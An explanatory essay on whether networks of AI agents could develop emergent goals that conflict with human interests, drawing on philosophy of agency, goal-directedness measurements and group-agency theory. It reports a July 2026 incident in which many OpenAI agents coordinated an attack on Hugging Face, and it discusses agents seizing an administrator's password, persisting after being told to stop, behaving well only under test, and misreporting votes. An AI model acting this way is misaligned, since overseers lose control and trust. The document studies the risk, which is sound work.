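# Whether a network of many machines could develop goals of its own that conflict with human interests

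## What the question asks

The question is whether many connected computers or programs could together come to pursue an outcome that no designer, owner or user chose. It belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence might cause harm and how people might prevent it. If the outcome conflicted with human interests, switching off one machine might not help, since no single machine need be at fault. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists "emergent agency" among seven factors that make groups of AI systems risky.

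### Networks of machines

In the simplest sense, a network is a set of machines that send each other signals. Each machine or program in it is a node. Most nodes on the internet do simple work. A laptop cuts an outgoing message into small pieces called packets and writes the destination address on each. A router, a machine that forwards packets, reads the address, looks it up in a table and passes the packet to the next router, which does the same. The router follows the same rule for a love letter and a bank transfer, and the rule doesn't depend on what the sender hopes to achieve.

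A newer kind of node is the AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. It is built on a language model, which is software that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of it. If a user asks an agent to book a trip, it might search for flights, find that the cheapest lands after the last train, look for a hotel near the airport and pay for both the flight and the hotel. Nobody specified those steps beforehand. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva write that such agents are less predictable than earlier autonomous systems. The earlier systems followed known rules, so people could more or less tell what they would do. Agents built on language models run on computations that are hard to inspect, and the same input can produce different outputs.

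Agents on a network send one another packets containing requests, advice, code and whole tasks. One agent may hand half its job to another, lend it a tool, or report that an approach has failed, and the receiving agent may then drop its plan. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that such groups were still relatively rare but already traded assets worth millions of dollars and recommended actions to military commanders.

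The question stopped being hypothetical in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files that month, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hammond and colleagues included no case study in their chapter on emergent agency because in February 2025 they knew of no example among advanced AI agents. Anyone writing it today would have to decide whether the July 2026 incident is one.

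### The terms

A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards, so that if a different action led there, the system would take that action instead. A woman cycling to the station has a goal, because if one bridge is closed she will cross by the other. A leaf drifting down the river may also end up near the station, but it has no goal, because if something blocks its channel it stays where it is.

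An agent is a system that has at least one goal in this sense. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues proposed what they present as the first formal causal definition. Roughly, agents are systems that would change their policy (their way of choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A dog that scratches at the door to get out qualifies, because if scratching stopped working and barking started to, the dog would learn to bark. A doorbell doesn't qualify, because it would make the same noise even if nobody ever came. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of agents as systems "moved by reasons" inspired this definition, according to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). The phrase "AI agent" is looser, since it labels a type of software. An observer still has to find out whether a particular program of that type steers towards anything, and towards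 what.

A feature of a group is emergent when it arises from the interaction of the parts and nobody designed it into any of them. One example is the way an ant colony chooses a nest. Colonies of *Temnothorax* live in hollow acorns, rotten twigs and cracks in rock, and have to move when the nest falls apart. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how they choose a new one. A scout that finds a suitable cavity leads nestmates to it, and each recruit inspects the site for itself and may start leading others. Recruitment is faster at better sites, so they fill up sooner. Once enough ants are inside, the scouts stop leading and start carrying the rest of the colony over.

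*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (Robinson, Feinerman and Franks, 2014) tested whether any single ant has to compare the sites. Every worker in six colonies wore a radio tag, and each colony was offered a good nest and a poor one. Automatic doors shut out any ant that had already been inside the other nest. With the nests far apart, all three colonies that faced the choice still moved into the good one, although none of their ants had been able to compare the two. With the nests close together, two of three colonies split between them under the restriction, but all three split when the doors let every ant visit both. The median time before carrying began was 38 minutes with or without the restriction. Six colonies is a small sample.

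Emergence is a weaker thing than having a goal. A traffic jam is emergent, and a traffic jam isn't after anything.

A collective agent is a group whose joint behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as one agent with a goal. People often treat companies this way. For example, someone who hears that a supermarket chain is trying to expand into a new city can make decent guesses about what it will do next without knowing any of its employees. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) base a formal test on this kind of prediction in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They mention an improvising jazz ensemble and a school of fish avoiding a predator, neither of which needs a leader.

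Connecting many agents doesn't by itself make them a single collective agent. In the first phase of an experiment in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), 25 AI agents were told to do something together. Each controlled a small patch of a canvas that all of them could see, and each produced an elaborate pattern with a sophisticated justification for it. But the canvas as a whole was a jumble, and an observer would have gained little by guessing what the group was trying to draw.

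Divergence is a conflict between what a system pursues and what the people affected by it want or need. Suppose a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down a quiet street because the detour saves each driver two minutes. The app is doing what its makers intended, but the traffic keeps residents awake. So an assigned goal, one that people gave the system on purpose or through its training, can diverge from human interests just as an emergent one can.

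None of these definitions refers to consciousness. Whether a network could feel anything is a separate question from whether it has goals, so a reader who is certain that no machine will ever be conscious can still ask whether a network of machines steers towards something. Nor could a reader work out what a network will do just from suspecting that it is conscious. Jørgensen and colleagues take a deliberately behavioural view, on which a group counts as a collective agent if calling it one helps to predict what it does. They don't claim that this covers everything philosophers mean by agency. Many earlier philosophers required more, for instance that the members form a picture of each other's minds.

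### Three claims that people run together

The claim that a network of machines might get a mind of its own could mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

In the least exotic case, one program with one goal runs on many machines. Software is easy to copy, and Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can spread the vast cost of training a model over millions of running copies. The computer worm is a crude early example, serving one author's purpose on thousands of infected machines. If a program of this kind has a bad goal, it had that goal before it was copied, and the network extends its reach. With language models, however, two copies of the same model may have different tasks and histories, and so may pursue quite different things. Running the same model on every machine therefore doesn't establish that there is one goal.

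A different claim is that many separate agents come to act as one. Each starts with its own task, perhaps from its own user, and the group develops a goal through the messages its members exchange. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that several simpler agents might inadvertently form a collective agent whose goals differ from those of every member. This is different from members simply sharing a goal. Passengers on a delayed train all want it to leave, but each would want that even if alone in the carriage, and the group has no further goal of its own.

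The boldest claim is that a network whose parts have no goals develops goals once it is large and connected enough, as in the old prediction that the internet will wake up. Its defenders have to explain where those goals come from. The example of ants gives them only limited support, because natural selection has shaped how ants respond to one another over a very long time, and nothing comparable has happened to routers.

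Large networks can also go badly wrong without pursuing any goal. In the "flash crash" of 2010, as the SIPRI essay recounts, escalating interactions between high-speed trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute collapse of the United States stock market that cost roughly a trillion dollars. The crash can be explained without supposing that the algorithms jointly wanted it. Still, people can be tempted to suspect intent behind such failures. When outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a technology contact's belief that superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* gives later explanations for three of the four outages: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of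 network capacity at Microsoft.

### The argument in four premises

The case for taking the worry seriously comes down to four premises.

1. A network can have a goal as a whole.
2. Such a goal can arise without anyone designing it.
3. The goal can conflict with human interests.
4. The network can act on the goal effectively enough to matter.

The premises must all be true of the same network at the same time, and examples from different systems may each meet only some of them. An ant colony plausibly has a goal that nobody designed, but it threatens nobody. Trading algorithms did great damage in 2010, though the system as a whole had no apparent goal. Because each premise is only about what can happen, together they establish at most that such a network is possible. Estimating how likely it is requires a different kind of evidence.

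The premises are also harder to defend for some versions of the claim than for others. If one program runs on many machines, it is fairly easy to say that the whole network has a goal, since the program already had one. The doubt is whether training can leave a program with a goal its developers did not intend. If separate agents come to act as one, the difficulty is showing that the group has a goal beyond its members' goals. If the parts have no goals to begin with, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 2.

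Whether a network can have a goal as a whole depends partly on how "goal" is defined. Hammond and colleagues follow Dennett in ascribing goals to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behavior. By this definition, a termite colony has the goal of building a mound even though no single termite does. Someone who thinks only a conscious mind can have a goal will reject this definition, and an experiment is unlikely to change their view.

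Until recently, the examples of advanced AI developing undesigned goals were mostly imagined. Hammond and colleagues, who call discussion of the subject "necessarily quite speculative", describe a group of moderation bots on a large social network. Developers program each bot only to increase engagement or to filter out unwelcome content, yet together the bots systematically shift users' political opinions. The story is plausible, but it omits the most important detail, which is how the bots would respond if opinions stopped moving. If they would change their approach, they have a goal, but if they would carry on exactly as before, the shift in opinion is a side effect, perhaps a very harmful one.

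A network can conflict with human interests even if none of its machines behaves badly. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, worry about social dilemmas, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Competent agents that each serve their own user faithfully can produce a poor result for the users as a group. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, describe a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and come home with a catch, so fewer captains have reason to heed the next warning. These examples make it plausible that a group can work against people's interests when most or all of its members mean well. They don't show that the group has a goal of its own, since the boats' behaviour can be explained without assuming that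 the fleet as a whole has one.

A group's goals and its ability to achieve them can vary independently, as Hammond and colleagues note, so a network might have an alarming goal but little ability to reach it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the gap between the two is shrinking. In a September 2026 essay that IBTimes UK quotes, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm more capable than the one in July could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a mass of hijacked computers under common control. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and his forecast depends on such a swarm being both more capable than the July one and inclined to act as it did.

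## The difference between executing commands and deciding

A network that sends a billion spam emails on its owner's orders can do a lot of damage, but anyone trying to predict what it will do next can study its owner. That isn't enough if the network decides for itself. The two kinds of network are hard to tell apart because every AI agent is a computer program carrying out instructions. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore looked for the difference in how a system behaves, though they have mostly considered single systems.

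### Predicting a system by its goal

According to Dennett, something has a goal if ascribing one to it helps us predict what it does. A thrown stone doesn't need a goal, because we can work out where it will land from its speed and the laws of physics. To predict when an alarm clock will ring, it's enough to know that its maker built it to ring at the set time. But the best way to predict a chess opponent's move is usually to assume that she wants to win and look for her strongest move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, in which we treat something as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them.

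*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that taking the stance assumes nothing about what the system is like inside. Philosophers disagree about what the stance's success proves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents as good evidence that they really are agents. *AI and World Models* (2026) gives that usefulness much less weight, arguing that people instinctively see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation, and that language models have learned from their training data to claim mental states they don't have. These are good reasons to discount what a chatbot says about itself, but they matter less when the evidence is what a program does to a server, which an observer can predict and check without talking to the program.

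*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by the outcome it is trying to bring about. A falling stone is clearly better described as a device, because physics explains why it follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can play well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a vast list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. So a system can be purely reactive and still be easier to understand as an agent.

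Suppose a program copies a company's files to server A every night. (All the numbers here are invented.) The program could be a device with the rule "send the files to A", or an agent whose goal is to have a safe copy by morning. With no evidence either way, each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5. Ten ordinary nights don't change these probabilities, because both hypotheses predict that the files will go to A.

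On the eleventh night A is down. If the program is a device, there is a 0.95 chance that it sends the files to A regardless and a 0.05 chance that some glitch sends them to server B. If it is an agent, there is a 0.80 chance that it uses B, a 0.10 chance that it tries A anyway and a 0.10 chance that it does nothing. The files go to B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

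P(agent) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.40 / 0.425 ≈ 0.94

Observations from one unusual night changed the probability of an agent, which observations from ten ordinary nights couldn't do. If the files had gone to the dead server, that probability would have dropped to about 0.10.

But a careful engineer might have written the rule "try A, and if A is down, use B", which predicts the eleventh night even better than the goal does. To tell the rule from the goal, the observer needs a night when B accepts the files but has a full disk and saves nothing. The backup rule would still send the files to B, while an agent that wanted a safe copy, and checked for one, would look for somewhere else. In the most general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues give longer rules a lower starting probability, so each clause added to make the device hypothesis fit a surprise lowers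 the rule's starting probability.

The experimenters tried a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid of walls and coloured balloons. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the calculation strongly favoured a device. When it headed straight for the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36, so an agent can be fairly incompetent. Following the walls counted as device behaviour, because "turn when there is a wall in front" explains the path better than a desire to avoid walls. The experimenters allowed for only four goals, one per balloon, so a triangle heading for a bare corner would have matched none of them.

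### Changing what an action does

The method in *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues object that it might therefore mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe, since it would look as though it were trying to stop the water. They also object that the method provides little evidence when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because behaviour that simple already has a very short description. Their own test is to change what an action brings about and check whether the behaviour changes. This rules out the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

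Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended 75% of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had a few tries to learn about the ice, will set off to the left in order to slide right. A mouse that only has a habit of turning right will keep doing so and usually miss the cheese.

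A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent, although the thermostat alone doesn't. They reach a similar conclusion about many trained AI systems, which stop learning when training ends. Language models have fixed settings after training too, but an AI agent built on one can read the result of its last action and try something different, so it may pass the test within a single task.

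Either mouse may sometimes go the wrong way, so it would be useful to measure how strongly a creature pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* does this by calculating how much better an observer can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. A random guesser gives each of the two directions a probability of 0.5 and scores −0.69 on average, the natural logarithm of 0.5. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but goes the wrong way 20% of the time scores −0.50 on average. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that never goes the wrong way.

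A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always runs towards it, because knowing about the cheese is equally useful for predicting both. Success at an easy task raises the score only a little, since many ways of behaving would have succeeded. The score is always zero for an outcome the system can't influence, so even a weather app that predicts rain very well scores zero for trying to make it rain.

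### From a thermostat to an agent that picks its own tasks

Few systems can be sorted neatly into those that execute commands and those that decide. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of seven abilities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning and acting without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle.

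It helps to ask separately whether a network chooses its means (how to get something done) and its ends (what to get done). A thermostat chooses neither, since the heater is its only means and a person sets the temperature.

Congestion control on the internet looks more impressive than a thermostat, because millions of machines together keep the links from clogging up without anyone directing the traffic. A computer sending a large file can't directly find out how much traffic the links along the route can carry, so its software raises the sending rate little by little and cuts it sharply when packets go missing. The classic versions of the software respond to missing packets whatever the cause, rather than trying to relieve congestion. They slow down even when the cause is a weak wireless signal, which slowing down doesn't fix. Engineers noticed the problem and wrote versions that cope better,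 so they did the adapting, as with the thermostat.

A network of hijacked computers waiting for orders is more dangerous than either, but it doesn't make any more decisions than they do. Its owner sends out the address of a website, and a hundred thousand machines flood the site with requests until it goes down. If the site moves to a new address, the machines keep attacking the old one until the owner sends a correction. Some of these networks have a list of spare servers to contact if the main one disappears, which is the same backup rule as in the file-copying example. The owner chooses the goal and nearly all the methods. The network's size and coordination make it frightening, but they have no bearing on whether it decides anything.

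Suppose a person tells a group of AI agents to turn a town against a planned wind farm. The agents invent local residents, post about noise, birds and house prices, and adjust the mix of topics according to which posts people share. They choose the means, perhaps including some that the person would never have thought of or would be ashamed to use, but the goal is still hers. She could check this by changing her mind and asking them to support the wind farm. If they switch sides, they were opposing it only on her behalf. If they keep campaigning against it, or stop passing on her messages, they are pursuing a goal she no longer has.

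An AI agent that picks its own sub-tasks has more freedom still. If it is told to make a company's website faster, it might decide to shrink the images, rewrite part of the database and get hold of an administrator's password. Each sub-task is a goal by the ordinary test, since the agent will try another way to get the password if the first attempt fails. But each is also a means to a faster website, which somebody else asked for. In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton say they think most current AI systems work this way, with people setting the goals and the systems free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They add that agency doesn't require this limit, since animals and people change their final goals as well as their sub-goals.

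The distinction between means and ends becomes unclear when instructions are vague. An agent told to make a company "more successful" has to decide whether success means profit, growth or contented customers. Its owner has left most of the choice between ends to the agent, though she may believe she left it only the means.

### What makes a goal a system's own

A goal can be a system's own even if someone else put it there. A woman's fear of heights may come from evolution and her love of football from her father, but both are hers. A better test than where a goal came from is what sustains it now. The goal has become the agent's own if the agent keeps it and works around attempts to change it, but not if the agent drops it as soon as the person who set it does.

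*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test, developed by Chiappetta and Mahari, that measures part of this by grading a system's sense of purpose. Purely reactive systems score zero, systems that can restate a goal but are easily talked out of it score higher, and systems that keep a goal for at least a short task score higher still. A high grade could be good, because an agent should ignore a stranger's attempt to redirect it, but ignoring its owner's attempt would be a problem.

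**Assigned goals** are usually on loan. A well-behaved booking agent stops looking for flights when its user cancels the trip.

**Instrumental goals** are goals a system pursues because they help with something else, like the administrator's password. They should disappear once they stop being useful, but they can be hard to tell from final goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if a system's actions can affect the final outcome only through some intermediate step, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. An agent that needs more computing power for everything it does will therefore look like one that wants computing power for its own sake. To tell the two apart, someone could offer the agent a way to finish the job without the extra power and see whether it still seeks it.

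A machine can learn a different goal from the one its trainers intended, because different goals may earn the same reward in training. A cleaning robot that trains only in rooms where the dirt is by the door might learn to look for dirt, or it might learn to go to the door. Its trainers couldn't tell which until someone moved the dirt.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a mild case of something similar. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to walk across a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes,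 one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key about two-thirds of the time and reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from descriptions of games in its training data, which seems plausible. But a model can be drawn to keys without having them as a goal. To show that the model had such a goal, the researchers would have needed to put an obstacle in front of a useless key and see whether the model went round it.

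Of the ways an agent can acquire a goal, taking one over from another agent matters most for networks. Suppose one agent tells another that the backups are urgent and everything else can wait, and the second agent drops its work to start on them. This is often good teamwork, but the second agent's user never asked for it, and if the message passes through several agents, it may become hard to find out who first wanted the backups or whether they still do. If the second agent stops when the sender says the backups are no longer needed, it is still only helping the sender. If it continues after both the sender and its own user have told it to stop, it is pursuing the backups as a goal of its own.

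### The charge that any behaviour fits some goal

Sceptics object that it means very little to say a network has a goal, because anyone who wants to find a goal in a system's behaviour can do so afterwards. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rock, which could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could likewise be said to have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The objection can also be put mathematically. If a system values every outcome equally, then every possible action is as good as any other, so this "goal" fits any behaviour.

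A claim that a system has a goal should predict what the system will do in situations it hasn't yet been in, where a plausible device without that goal would do something else. Anyone who thinks that the rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill should expect it to go round a wall, which it won't do. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) describes behaviour that would pass this test: things with goals reach the same end from many starting points and can usually get past obstacles. The claim that the wind-farm agents are trying to change the town's opinion can be tested in this way, because it would be wrong if they kept posting messages that had stopped working.

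Some goals are too easy to satisfy to be worth ascribing. Any system that always does the same thing can be said to have the goal of doing that thing. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this by letting an observer exclude a system's own actions from the things it might be aiming at. An observer who does this would not count a chatbot as goal-directed merely for producing the words it produced. Another option is to penalise complicated goals, so that a simple goal is favoured over one with a special exception for every odd thing the system has done.

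This answer seems good enough to justify talking about a system's goal, but it doesn't guarantee that an observer will find the right one. Two different goals may predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone cares about, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) allows that there may then be no fact about which one the system has. An observer can make a sensible first guess about an animal's goal from a short list (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), but there is no such list for language models. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved that there are limits to how well an observer can use a system's past behaviour to predict what it will do in a new environment, even if a model of the world guides its actions. Arghal and colleagues also note that a system with a bad goal could behave well during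 a test because behaving well serves the goal.

Abel and colleagues draw the broader conclusion from such examples that whether something is an agent always depends on a frame, meaning a set of choices the observer has to make first: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causes to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. They call these choices arbitrary. The boundary matters for the hijacked computers because the machines alone are a device, while a system that also includes the owner is an agent.

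This makes agency only partly a matter of opinion. Once an observer has drawn the boundary around the machines, whether they find the website's new address without help is a matter of fact. Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing the one that predicts or explains most, although they leave the matter open and say that their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more pessimistic, and criticises both inferring goals from behaviour and looking for them inside a model. Still, people who disagree about whether a network has a goal should first check that they are talking about the same machines and agree on whether the owner is included, because that may resolve most of their disagreement.

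### Measurements on language models

Researchers have begun to measure how fully language models use their abilities to pursue the goals people give them. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested each model's abilities on small tasks, then calculated how well it should do on a larger task if it used them fully. A model scores 0 if it does no better than random choice and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. In an invented example, if random choices would build a tower 10 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would build one of 20 cm, and the model builds one of 16 cm, it scores 0.6.

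The real tasks involved stacking blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. Measuring a block several times gave a better estimate. The models took many measurements when estimating a height was the whole task, but every model took significantly fewer when it was the first step of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

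This is not very reassuring, partly because the eight models are from early 2025 or before, and AI companies have replaced them several times since. More importantly, Everitt and colleagues measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt. They point out that a model may have learned in training to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, which could compete with careful measuring. A low score may therefore mean that a model isn't pursuing much of anything, or that it is pursuing something else, and the second possibility matters more for goals nobody intended.

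Reading a model's plans is another way to look for a goal. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), models from several companies played the board game Risk and wrote down a plan each turn. Gemini explicitly mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Models gained about 5.2 territories on average in turns when they mentioned it, compared with 4.1 in turns when they didn't. That gap may partly reflect other differences between the models, since most of the mentions came from Gemini. People trying to win at Risk don't usually remind themselves of that goal every turn, so a model that rarely mentions winning may be trying just as hard.

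Arghal and colleagues examined GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They trained a separate program to reconstruct a map of the grid from that activity. The maps were blurry, but usually put the model and the goal near the right squares. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model wasn't trying to reach the goal, when it may have been trying and got lost.

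This is promising, but it comes from one small model on a simple grid that the model could see in full. It's also unclear how much the model uses the map. In preliminary tests, the researchers changed its choice of moves only when they altered its internal activity in every layer at once.

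## When a goal belongs to the network and not to its parts

The tests for single agents examine one system, such as a mouse or a language model on a grid. A network is harder to test because its members may have goals too. If they all share a goal, attributing it to the network as well might predict nothing new. Philosophers have long argued about the same problem in companies, courts and committees. Christian List and Philip Pettit's influential defence of the view that some groups have minds of their own rests partly on a puzzle about voting.

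### How a group can reach a verdict that most members reject

Suppose three machines guard a company's network. They must block a request only if its source is unknown and it asks for privileged data. A request arrives, and the machines disagree about it:

| | Unknown source? | Privileged data? | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine B | Yes | No | No |
| Machine C | No | Yes | No |
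| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each machine has applied the rule correctly to what it believes, but the majority's answers, taken together, break the rule. If the machines vote on whether to block the request, it gets through by two votes to one. If they vote on each of the two conditions and then apply the rule to the results, the network blocks the request.

Courts have the same problem. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit takes an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so a court that votes ground by ground will refuse the retrial.

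A group can even reach a verdict that all its members reject. Suppose the machines must also check that the request came outside office hours. Machine A votes yes on the first two conditions, B on the first and third, and C on the second and third. Each condition passes two votes to one, so the network blocks the request, though no machine would have blocked it alone.

Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. In 2002 he and List proved that a cleverer voting system can't remove it. When questions are logically connected, as these are, no procedure can do all of the following:

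- accept any consistent set of answers from each member;
- always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers;
- count every member equally;
- settle each question using only the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

So a group has to give up at least one of these demands. It could require a larger majority and accept that some questions will go unanswered. With three connected questions, a majority of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency, but three machines can reach that only if they all agree, and they don't all agree on any question in the table. The group could instead let one machine decide everything, but that would waste whatever the other two had detected. List and Pettit prefer to give up the last demand, as the network does when it votes on the conditions. Its decision to block then depends on the votes about the source and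 the data, not on a vote about blocking.

An observer can't predict what the network will do just from knowing that two of the machines would let the request through. The result is determined by the machines' answers to all the questions together with the voting procedure. Another network whose machines gave exactly the same answers could treat the request differently if it counted the votes differently. List (2021) says in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a group's attitudes can depend on its members' attitudes in this "holistic" way, without matching them question by question.

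### Why a verdict isn't a goal

The voting result doesn't show that the network has a goal. Suppose the company changes its software so that blocked requests go straight through to the database, which is exactly what the network was supposed to prevent. The machines will keep voting and the network will keep blocking requests. By the tests for single agents, the network is therefore a device. The rule for counting votes is enough to explain why its verdict differs from most of the machines' verdicts.

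List's definition of an agent requires more than judgements. An agent has states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and it can act on the two together. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. The three machines have a joint view about the source of the request and can act on it by blocking, but they have no joint view about how they would like things to turn out.

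A group could vote on aims as well as facts, and the same mathematics would apply, so it might adopt an aim that most of its members reject. But to have a goal in the sense that matters here, the group must also notice when it is failing and change what it does. A committee that resolves to plant a wood, for example, would have to find out if the saplings died and then try a different species.

Critics also doubt that members will vote honestly. Suppose machine B is an AI agent with the goal of letting the request through. If it falsely reports that the source is known, the condition that the source is unknown fails by two votes to one and the request gets through. B's goal would then explain the outcome, and attributing a mind to the network would add nothing. A simple filter has no goal that would lead it to misreport the source, so this objection is strongest against groups of capable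 agents, which are also the groups that people worry about.

Another difficulty is that the network in the example is most independent of its members when it is most mechanical. If the machines instead noticed that their answers clashed, discussed them and voted again, the process would look much more like thinking. But critics reply that the result would reflect persuasion and bargaining among the members. List and Pettit see the same discussion as a group mind reflecting on its own views, so the disagreement is partly about how to describe a process that both sides accept.

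*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of whether the dilemma commits social scientists to group minds. The test found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and the paper concludes that the theory of combining judgements is useful for designing institutions but doesn't settle what exists. That seems right if we consider only the voting results, but List has another argument for group agents that doesn't depend on them.

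### The argument from explanation

List argues that social scientists can't explain how some organisations behave without treating them as agents. Economists predict what a firm will do by assuming that it pursues profit, and international relations scholars modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a strategic game. A profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. List says that if we can't explain what something does without supposing that it has a certain property, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. The reason is provisional because a better theory might not need the supposition. People believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields on similar grounds.

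This argument doesn't count every group as an agent. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, because treating them as one agent explains nothing. List also excludes striking workers and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. They may coordinate closely and share intentions, but he thinks the agents are still the individual people. By this standard, AI agents that divide up a job and share their results are not necessarily a single agent. But conflict among them wouldn't rule it out, since a company can pursue profit while its managers fight over how to do it.

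List suggests thinking of an organisation as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of chips. He notes, however, that people make up a company, whereas they usually only design an AI system and set it going. A network of AI agents is closer to a company in this respect, because the agents make it up and its behaviour depends on theirs. List observes that research on multi-agent systems has mostly studied how the agents affect one another, with less attention to whether the whole system becomes an agent.

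The word "can't" is the difficulty in his argument, because someone who knew everything about a firm's employees might be able to predict the firm's behaviour without mentioning what the firm wants.

### The objection that group goals are shorthand

Individualists say that talk about a group's goals is really talk about its members. On this view, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is short for saying that its managers, directors or shareholders intend to. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig has developed this view in detail, and Bratman explains and criticises it in a review of Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017).

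When two people paint a house together, Ludwig argues, there is one event with two agents. He treats institutions the same way. On his account, the statement that the US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation was constitutional means that each member of the Court was an agent of that ruling. The Court is not an additional agent, although the statement seems to be about one.

He also argues that institutions have too few beliefs and desires to be agents. On this view, a belief or desire makes sense only as part of a large web of others. Someone who wants tea also believes that it is drinkable, that kettles heat water, and countless other things. A committee's mind, Ludwig writes, "can really be quite empty except for a handful of thoughts", such as a view on the budget.

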